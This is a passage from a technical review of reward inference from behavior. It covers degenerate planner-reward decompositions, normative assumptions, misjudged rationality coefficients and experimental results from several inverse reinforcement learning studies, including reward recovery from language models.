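A critic later objected that the same reasoning would defeat Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. A degenerate explanation could have no initial conditions and a single law stating that exactly these events happen. Another could list all the events as initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation, for the same reason as before. Yet most people think Occam's razor works in physics.

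The critic also suggested that the sensible pair might be the simplest way to generate her behavior. The degenerate pairs all contain a program for π. If the shortest such program works by running the sensible planner on the sensible reward, each degenerate pair contains the sensible pair and is slightly longer. The sensible pair's complexity doesn't count against this suggestion, since her behavior is complicated too.

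This criticism is fair, because the conjecture compares two lengths that nobody knows. One defense of the conjecture compares the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into her behavior and a detailed map of her biases should be larger than one that unpacks into her behavior alone. But that holds only if no short program can compute the map from the behavior, which is the point in dispute.

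The comparison with physics is less convincing. A physicist who only wants to predict events can safely use a degenerate explanation, because it makes the same predictions. The critic answered that scientists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, such as if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. A law that only lists the actual events would imply that posting them would have made no difference.

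But physicists can test such claims by running experiments with different initial conditions, so they see the same laws applied to many inputs. An observer of one person sees her planner applied only to her own reward. And even if the sensible pair of planner and reward were the simplest, its negation would be only a few bits longer. Two canceling minus signs are harmless in a physical theory, but here the agent maximizes the reward without the planner, so only one of the minus signs remains.

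Two bits of extra information would be enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs, but others almost as degenerate would take their place. Armstrong and Mindermann give a counterexample to the proposal that planner and reward should be about equally complex. A simple rule could divide all situations into two groups, with the indifferent planner and zero reward used in one group and the greedy planner and the copying reward used in the other.

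Taking running time into account doesn't help either. The indifferent planner takes about as long as computing her behavior directly. The greedy planner is slower because it computes her behavior once for every action it compares. But if planners can read the reward's program, a planner can detect the copying reward and skip the comparisons.

### Adding assumptions about the person

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation of the person can supply. One example is the assumption that β is positive. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

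A single label such as "she would rather be healthy than ill" rules out the exact negation of a sensible reward. But a planner can also flip only part of a reward. Suppose her reward is R₁ + R₂, where R₁ is about health and R₂ is about money. The reward R₁ − R₂ explains the same behavior if she acts sensibly about health but against her own preferences about money. With ten such parts there are 1,024 combinations of signs, and it takes ten labels to identify the right one.

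Partial labeling is still useful to a maximin agent. If the designer has labeled only health, and the baseline has value 0 under both rewards, the worst case over R₁ + R₂ and R₁ − R₂ is

E[R₁ | π] − |E[R₂ | π]|.

The agent therefore has a reason to improve her health, as long as this doesn't change her finances too much in either direction. Each new label gives the agent something else to pursue. This assumes that the designer considers only planners that flip whole parts of the reward. If a planner may also ignore the reward, the label must include a minimum strength. Otherwise, under some hypotheses she will barely care about health, and improving it will again tie with the baseline.

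Nobody can label everything by hand, so it matters how far a few labels generalize. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, an algorithm can learn the categories of preference, belief and bias from a few examples, then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels.

In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for the algorithm to sort new, unlabeled cases correctly, and a smarter algorithm would have the same trouble. For example, the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally close to a matter of taste, and the moral preference for purity uses some of the same brain machinery as disgust.

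Written sources can't replace the first labels. Without some idea of what a preference is, an algorithm that reads a psychology paper learns only that a person wrote it. One simple explanation of everything people write is that they are fully rational and write whatever has the effect they want, whether or not it is true. A person's statement that she wishes she exercised more raises a similar problem, because it is also part of her behavior.

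A comment on Armstrong's post proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, someone may watch television every evening while approving of exercise. Her values are presumably the same in both cases, so the difference must come from bias. The comparison may therefore reduce the number of labels the designer needs, but it can't distinguish her values from their negation, because the same difference would appear if her values were the opposite and the way they produced both her actions and her approval were also reversed.

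### Looking at how the person decides

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so how a person reaches a decision may contain evidence that her behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she stays in for a final comparison of hands.

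She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that his hand is probably stronger. The reward functions for these two goals are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

Suppose we could read the program she follows. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 1/2, she seems to want money. If it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior and calls when that chance is below 1/2, she seems to want Bob to win.

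This works only if the quantity labeled "chance of winning" in the program is an estimate of that chance. The signals in Alice's brain aren't labeled, so somebody would have to establish what each one stands for. Even then, the observer has to assume that a rule that makes her more likely to win is there because she wants to win, rather than because she wants to lose and is bad at it.

Watching Alice when she already knows Bob's cards would also distinguish between the two explanations. When she knows her hand is better, she calls if she wants the money and folds if she wants Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we can draw this conclusion only because we already assume a lot about how people act on what they know.

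### Tasks with a known goal

If the designer knows what a person wants in one task, the person's behavior there reveals something about her planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier methods based on this idea. Some use tasks with known rewards to estimate β or to find out what a person believes about her environment. Another uses the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad to estimate a driver's skill.

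The person's beliefs can also be unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a player serving in a game, whose reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. If the reward is fixed and the form of the player's beliefs is restricted in some ways, the player's behavior can identify what they think each action will lead to.

The same approach can settle the sign of β. Suppose the designer pays the person for pressing a green button but not a red one, and the payment matters to the person as much as the difference between X and Y. The arithmetic is the same as before, so it takes about seven trials on average to favor β = 1 over β = −1 by a factor of 20.

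That can be enough to free the agent described at the start of this section, which was permanently stuck. Its lowest value of q was 0.01, and its highest value of p was 0.1. A likelihood ratio above 11 brings p below 0.01. Each press changes the ratio by a factor of about 2.7, so reaching that ratio takes three more green presses than red ones, or about seven trials on average. After that, enough observations of X and Y will make u more probable than −u under every distribution in the agent's set.

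The designer has to assume that she wants the money and that her β has the same sign in both tasks. The first assumption is normative, though hardly controversial. The second is riskier, because someone can be sensible about small payments and still get larger decisions systematically wrong.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict the reward directly from behavior, without modeling the planner. The training examples come from tasks with known rewards. The behavior can be clumsy, or a gesture that was never meant to achieve the goal. If people in the examples reliably did the opposite of what they wanted, the network would learn to reverse their behavior. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the predictions are as good as the behavior allows, provided that behavior in the new tasks comes from the same distribution as in the training examples. No one can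 check this condition from the behavior alone when the rewards in the new tasks are unknown.

### A person who misperceives results

A planner can also be wrong because the person misjudges what happened to her. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a person who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, like slot machines. She learns from what she perceives, and an observer sees only her choices.

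Suppose she perceives a success as a success with probability a, and a failure as a success with probability b. If a machine's true success rate is μ, she experiences a rate of

a·μ + b·(1 − μ).

Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices follow the same distribution as those of an unbiased person whose machines really have these rates, so no test based on her choices alone can tell the two people apart better than chance.

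The extreme cases bring back both the negated and the constant hypotheses. Suppose two machines succeed 80% and 20% of the time. If a = 0 and b = 1, she perceives every result as its opposite, so she experiences success rates of 20% and 80% and learns to prefer the worse machine. If a and b are both 1/2, she experiences a 50% success rate on each machine, and her choices show no lasting preference for either.

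An observer who can interfere may do better if the person's bias depends on her beliefs. Under *confirmation bias*, the more confident she is in a machine, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes. The observer makes her play her favorite machine and forces it to fail many times in a row. An unbiased person learns from the failures and leaves the machine, while a biased one stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that if she starts out confident enough, the observer can identify the bias from her next choice with an arbitrarily small chance of error by making the run of failures long enough.

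The test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on her beliefs. When b = 0, for example, she perceives every failure correctly and responds as an unbiased person would. It is still an open question whether an observer who can't interfere could ever detect confirmation bias.

The test also depends on her wanting successes. Someone who wanted failures and perceived them correctly would also stay at a machine that kept failing. So an observer who doesn't know which result she wants can't tell whether she is overlooking the failures or wants them.

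### How well the behavior serves a goal

Another approach is to leave out the planner and look for the goal that the behavior serves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how goal-directed a behavior is toward a utility U by how well the hypothesis that someone is optimizing U predicts that behavior. But prediction alone can't distinguish U from −U if the predictions also allow for people who do worse than chance, as a negative β does, because both utilities then get the same score.

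A different proposal counts only success. It gives a goal U a probability proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / (the share of random policies that serve U at least as well as the person's own),

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. A goal scores highly if it is simple and few random policies serve it as well as hers does.

Suppose she makes ten comparisons between X and Y and picks X nine times, and a random policy decides each comparison by a coin toss:

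| Goal | Share of random policies that do at least as well | Factor in the goal's favor |
|---|---|---|
| u: choose X as often as possible | 11/1,024 | 93 |
| −u: choose X as rarely as possible | 1,023/1,024 | 1 |
| Constant | 1,024/1,024 | 1 |
| Copying: make exactly her ten choices | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |

If u and −u are equally simple, u is 93 times as probable. The copying reward's factor is 11 times as high as u's, but specifying which of the ten comparisons was the exception takes at least 3.3 bits, which cancels almost all of that advantage. A constant is simpler than u, so it may take a longer record of consistent choices to make u more probable than the constant.

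Policies chosen by coin toss are a poor standard of comparison for long records of behavior. If a description of her brain is much shorter than a list of everything she ever does, a reward for copying her can be described briefly, while almost no random policy matches her behavior. The copying reward would then easily outrank the alternatives. The proposal therefore draws random policies from a distribution that favors simple ones. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, so a real system could only estimate these probabilities.

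This measure distinguishes u from −u by assuming that people serve their own goals better than chance. This normative assumption is similar to assuming a positive β, but it doesn't require a specific model of choice. If someone is systematically wrong about what is good for her, the measure favors the reversed goal, and favors it more strongly the more consistent her mistakes are.

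## How often does exclusion succeed in experiments?

To measure how often exclusion succeeds, a researcher could simulate many people with known rewards, infer a set of hypotheses from each person's behavior, and count how often the set still contains a constant reward or the negation of the true one. None of the experiments in this section reports such a count. Most report how well an agent performs with the inferred reward, as do the tests by Kim and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues in earlier sections. Others report how often the inferred reward ranks two options correctly, or how often an inferred range contains the true value.

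These measures don't clearly separate excluding the constant, getting the sign right and learning a reward that is good enough for planning. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 10, 0 and −5, and an algorithm estimates them as 4, 5 and −5. The estimate isn't constant, and it ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so it is far from a reversal. But the agent picks B and gets 0 instead of 10. An estimate of 10, −5 and 0 also ranks one pair wrong, but the agent picks A and gets the full 10.

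It helps to know what each measure would be for a constant or reversed reward:

| Measure | Correct reward | Constant reward, if the agent then chooses at random | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Normalized return | 100 | 0 | Usually below 0 |
| Normalized regret | 0 | 1 | Usually above 1 |

Normalized regret is how far the agent falls short of the best policy, divided by how far a random policy falls short of it. In the example, picking B gives a regret of 1.2, and picking C, the worst option, gives 1.8. So a regret above 1 indicates a serious mistake but doesn't prove that the sign is wrong.

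### When the designer misjudges β

The assumed rationality coefficient β determines how much a designer concludes from each choice. Suppose a person with utility u, for whom X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, has a β of only 0.1, so she picks X 52.5% of the time. A designer who assumes β = 1 watches her make five comparisons. There is a 16% chance that she picks Y at least four times. If she does, the designer calculates that −u fits at least 20 times better than u and drops u, the true hypothesis. With the correct β, −u would fit the same data less than 1.7 times better than u, and the designer would keep both hypotheses.

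Overestimating β can reverse her preferences when there is little data, but with more data it can erase them instead. The constant hypothesis predicts that she picks X 50% of the time, which is much closer to 52.5% than the 73.1% that u predicts with β = 1. After about 32 comparisons on average, the constant hypothesis fits 20 times better than u.

Underestimating β mostly wastes data. If her β is 1 and the designer assumes 0.1, the designer needs about 65 comparisons on average, instead of 7, to favor u over −u by a factor of 20.

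*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same asymmetry in simulations. Simulated people moved through 10-by-10 grids of squares in four colors, where the reward depended on the color. They gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping a robot partway along its route. The researchers either assumed β = 1 or fitted β beforehand, using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. The fitted values were off by only about 0.05 on average, and the rewards inferred with them were almost as good as those inferred with the true β. Assuming β = 1 gave much worse results when the feedback was very noisy, while underestimating β did little harm to the agent's performance.

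Ghosal and colleagues partly explain this with a proof that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also claim that if she never makes a mistake, her true reward is a best fit whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim isn't true in general. If two options are worth 0.8 and 0.6 to her and she always picks the first, values of 1 and 0 fit her choices better, even though they exaggerate the gap between the options. This matches their simulations, where underestimating β increased the error in the inferred reward values but not the agent's regret.

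The definition of the candidate rewards had already excluded the zero reward, because each candidate is a list of four numbers, one for each color, whose squares add up to 1. But a reward of 0.5 for every color meets this condition, and it makes any two routes through the same number of colored squares equally good. The negation of each candidate also meets the condition, so the sign of the reward depends on assuming that β is positive. When the researchers calculated the best-fitting β exactly, they searched only positive values.

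### Systematic mistakes

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who undervalue the future, judge an experience by its most intense moments, or overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for the first two biases but not for optimism. For people who both undervalued the future and focused on intense moments, the average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases.

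Since 0.37 is well below 1, the typical mistake probably blurred these people's preferences rather than reversing them. But if a complete reversal has a regret of 1.8, as in the example with A, B and C, the average would also be 0.37 if about a fifth of the runs ended in complete reversal and the rest had no regret.

At some extreme levels of bias, behavior revealed almost nothing about the reward. This happened with very strong optimism or pessimism, and with short-sighted people who gave each further step only a tenth of the weight of the one before. All the sampled rewards then explained the behavior about equally well, so excluding any of them with a relative-likelihood cut would take a great deal of data. The Boltzmann model fitted the short-sighted people closely and the extreme optimists badly, but it could not identify the reward in either case, so a good fit does not rule out this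 problem.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The screen displayed the value of each color, so the researchers knew which reward participants were supposed to pursue. Demonstrations were difficult because the marker kept sliding unless the participant pressed a key in time. Fitting β on four of the rewards improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but did not clearly help with comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the algorithm chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values may overstate the evidence.

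The best kind of feedback for determining the sign of a preference depends on what else is unknown. In a toy model by Ghosal and colleagues, a person cares about one issue, in one of two opposite directions. If there is only one possible issue, asking her to compare the two extreme options always reveals more than letting her choose freely, because she may freely choose a mild option that reveals little. If there are several possible issues, the comparison may concern one she doesn't care about. Free choice can then reveal more if she chooses reliably enough. In their worked example, free choice became better when her reliability, β, reached around 1.

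Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about misjudging β in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated people with four values of β, from random to optimal behavior, and tested every pairing of real and assumed β with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 repetitions. With few demonstrations, the inferred policy was best when the algorithm assumed the person was less reliable than they really were. With more demonstrations, assuming the correct β mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still safer than an overestimate.

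Their measure was the average difference between the person's probability of taking the best action and the learned policy's. This doesn't separate blurring from reversal either. With the five actions in their grids, a Boltzmann model with a constant reward gives the best action a probability of 20%, and one with a reversed reward gives it less. The averages don't show in how many runs the learned policy's probability was below 20%.

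### How often the inferred range contains the truth

The same paper comes closer to measuring exclusion in a test with the correct β. Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids, each with its own reward for every square, and gave each algorithm five demonstrations of five steps each. Each algorithm returned a probability distribution over rewards. The researchers checked how often a square's true reward fell within the range to which the algorithm assigned 90% probability.

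They compared their new method, QVIRL, with AVRIL, an older approximation, and ValueWalk, a slower but more exact method that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024. ValueWalk samples possible long-run values for the actions and calculates the reward from them, because calculating long-run values from a reward requires solving a whole planning problem each time.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% range | Return when planning for the average reward | Return when planning cautiously |
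|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 | 76 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 | 67 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 | 37 |

Returns are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100. Cautious planning maximizes the average return over the worst 10% of the algorithm's distribution, so it is a less extreme form of maximin. It lowered returns only slightly when the distribution was accurate and raised them a lot when it wasn't.

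AVRIL's ranges excluded the true reward for almost half of the squares, and an agent that planned with its average reward did worse than a random policy. A smaller test suggests that the estimated reward was nearly constant, though reversed preferences could also explain the poor result. In a 3 by 3 grid with a goal worth 100 and an obstacle worth −30, AVRIL's reward estimates stayed close to 0 for almost every square. In five of the nine squares, its standard deviation was also far too small, at less than 0.2 when the correct value was between 40 and 64. Its predictions of the person's actions still agreed with the data, presumably because tiny differences in reward were enough to explain the actions as long as they were in the right order.

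AVRIL's results warrant some caution because it was the competitor to ValueWalk in this study. In the larger test, however, the researchers favored AVRIL by choosing a setting to bring its results close to ValueWalk's.

Even the accurate methods didn't exclude any hypothesis completely. They started from a normal distribution for each square's reward, which allows every combination of rewards, including constants and the negation of the true reward. Noisy choices never rule these out completely, so a maximin agent that considered all of these hypotheses would still have no reason to act.

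Cautious planning avoids this by averaging over the worst 10% of the distribution instead of using only the worst reward. Under ValueWalk's distribution, its cautious policy averaged 62 in the worst 10% of cases, while a random policy averaged −17. This suggests that 25 observed steps had made the most harmful hypotheses improbable enough for an agent to act on what it had learned.

However, this protection would also lead a cautious agent to reject the policy that was best under the true reward. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the algorithm couldn't determine whether many of the others were good or bad. The best policy didn't avoid these uncertain squares, so it earned −4 in its worst 10% of cases.

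### When the observer is wrong about the options

An observer who knows β can still misread a choice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she considered both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

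This kind of mistake can turn evidence for u into evidence for −u. Let D be an option worth −20 under u, and suppose a person with utility u and β = 0.1 can choose only between C, worth −5, and D. She picks C. What the observer concludes depends on which options the observer thinks she had:

| Options the observer assumes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| C and D (correct) | 4.5 to 1 in favor of u |
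| A, B, C and D | 1.2 to 1 in favor of −u |
| A, B and C | 3.9 to 1 in favor of −u |

If the observer assumes that she could choose from A, B and C, she seems to have picked the worst option under u. Three such choices are enough to wrongly exclude u at a cutoff of 1/20, and more of them only strengthen the mistake.

Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error about the options in four simulated grids with lava and a goal, running 24 simulations for each kind. The median loss was 0 for every kind, so a wrong set of options often made no difference to the robot's policy. The worst losses occurred when the robot wrongly thought the person had the best option and also overlooked some options she had, as in the last row of the table. These losses were about ten times as large as the worst from the two most similar kinds of error.

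The loss is measured relative to a robot with the same data and a correct set of options. It can be negative, since an error may happen to make the robot more confident in the true reward. The losses and gains provably cancel out on average if the person would pick the same option from either set, and if the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. This is reassuring only for a designer whose errors are equally likely in both directions.

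In a more realistic experiment with a one-sided error, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava. The robot thought she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It therefore misjudged her reward and lost 0.67, in a grid where reaching the goal was worth 2.

Every candidate reward in these experiments gave the goal a weight of 2, which excluded constant rewards and complete negations before the robot saw any data. Only the robot's conclusions about the lava and the time penalty could be reversed, so it could not come to believe the complete opposite of the true reward, as Freedman and colleagues warn a robot may.

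### Rewards recovered from language models

Some recent experiments infer rewards from the behavior of language models instead of people. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a language model to avoid toxic language, using a reward from an automatic toxicity classifier. They then try to recover that reward from pairs of texts, one by the trained model and one by the original. They represent a reward as a weighted sum of text features and use the Boltzmann formula for two options.

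Before the algorithm receives any data, its most probable reward gives every feature a weight of zero and is therefore constant, and every other reward is as probable as its negation. For models trained for low toxicity, the recovered rewards ranked 75% of pairs correctly at 1 billion parameters and 77% at 8 billion. For models trained for helpfulness, they ranked 73% correctly at both sizes. These results are strong evidence against a constant reward, which could only rank pairs by guessing. Even with just 100 pairs, guessing would reach 75% less than once in a million attempts.

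Bou and colleagues label the trained model's text as the better one in every pair, and these labels determine the sign of the inferred reward. Swapping them would negate each inferred reward without changing the confidence in it. Their measure of the remaining ambiguity, which is based on the volume of the probability distribution, would also stay the same, so a fall in this measure is no evidence that the sign is right.

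The labels are a reasonable assumption for an audit of what a model learned in training. If the method worked on the GPT-2 model that OpenAI accidentally trained with a flipped reward, it would recover the flipped reward. That result would correctly describe the training, but an agent that used it to serve people would do the opposite of what they wanted.

The researchers also tested whether the recovered reward was good enough for training. They split the data into five rounds, updated the distribution after each, and used the average reward to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did, and the text stayed fluent.

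The share of pairs ranked correctly would not have predicted this difference, since it was 76.0% for the reward inferred in a single round and 75.2% for the reward after five rounds. The five-round reward was somewhat better at separating toxic from non-toxic texts. It scored a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one with a probability of 83%, compared with 80% for the single-round reward.

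Bou and colleagues also report that the predicted probabilities are reliable, but some of their numbers are inconsistent. When a reward ranks a pair wrongly, the squared error of its prediction is above 0.25. If this happens for 25% of pairs, the average squared error must be above 0.06, but they report 0.053. They rescaled the probabilities before scoring them, which may explain this.

None of these studies applied maximin to the rewards it inferred. The table lists what each one assumed, what it excluded and what it measured:

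| Study | Model of the person | Data | How it treats constants and negations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Boltzmann-rational, with β set to 1 or fitted | Simulated grids; 35 trials with seven people | Candidates exclude the zero reward; a positive β settles the sign | Average regret of 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with fitted β, for two combined biases; reversals not counted |
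| Bajgar and colleagues, correct β | Boltzmann-rational, β = 2 | 100 grids, five demonstrations each | Both become less probable, but neither is excluded | 90% range contains the true reward for 90% of squares with QVIRL and 52% with AVRIL |
| Bajgar and colleagues, wrong β | Boltzmann-rational, four values of β | 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, 30 repetitions | No count of either | Slight underestimates safer than overestimates |
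| Freedman and colleagues | Boltzmann-rational, with a wrong set of options | 24 simulations for each of five kinds of error | A fixed goal weight excludes constants and complete negations in advance | Median loss of 0 for every kind, with rare large losses; reversals not counted |
| Bou and colleagues | Boltzmann formula for pairs of texts | Texts from trained and original language models | Accuracy is evidence against the constant; labels settle the sign | 73% to 77% of pairs ranked correctly; first-round reward failed in training |
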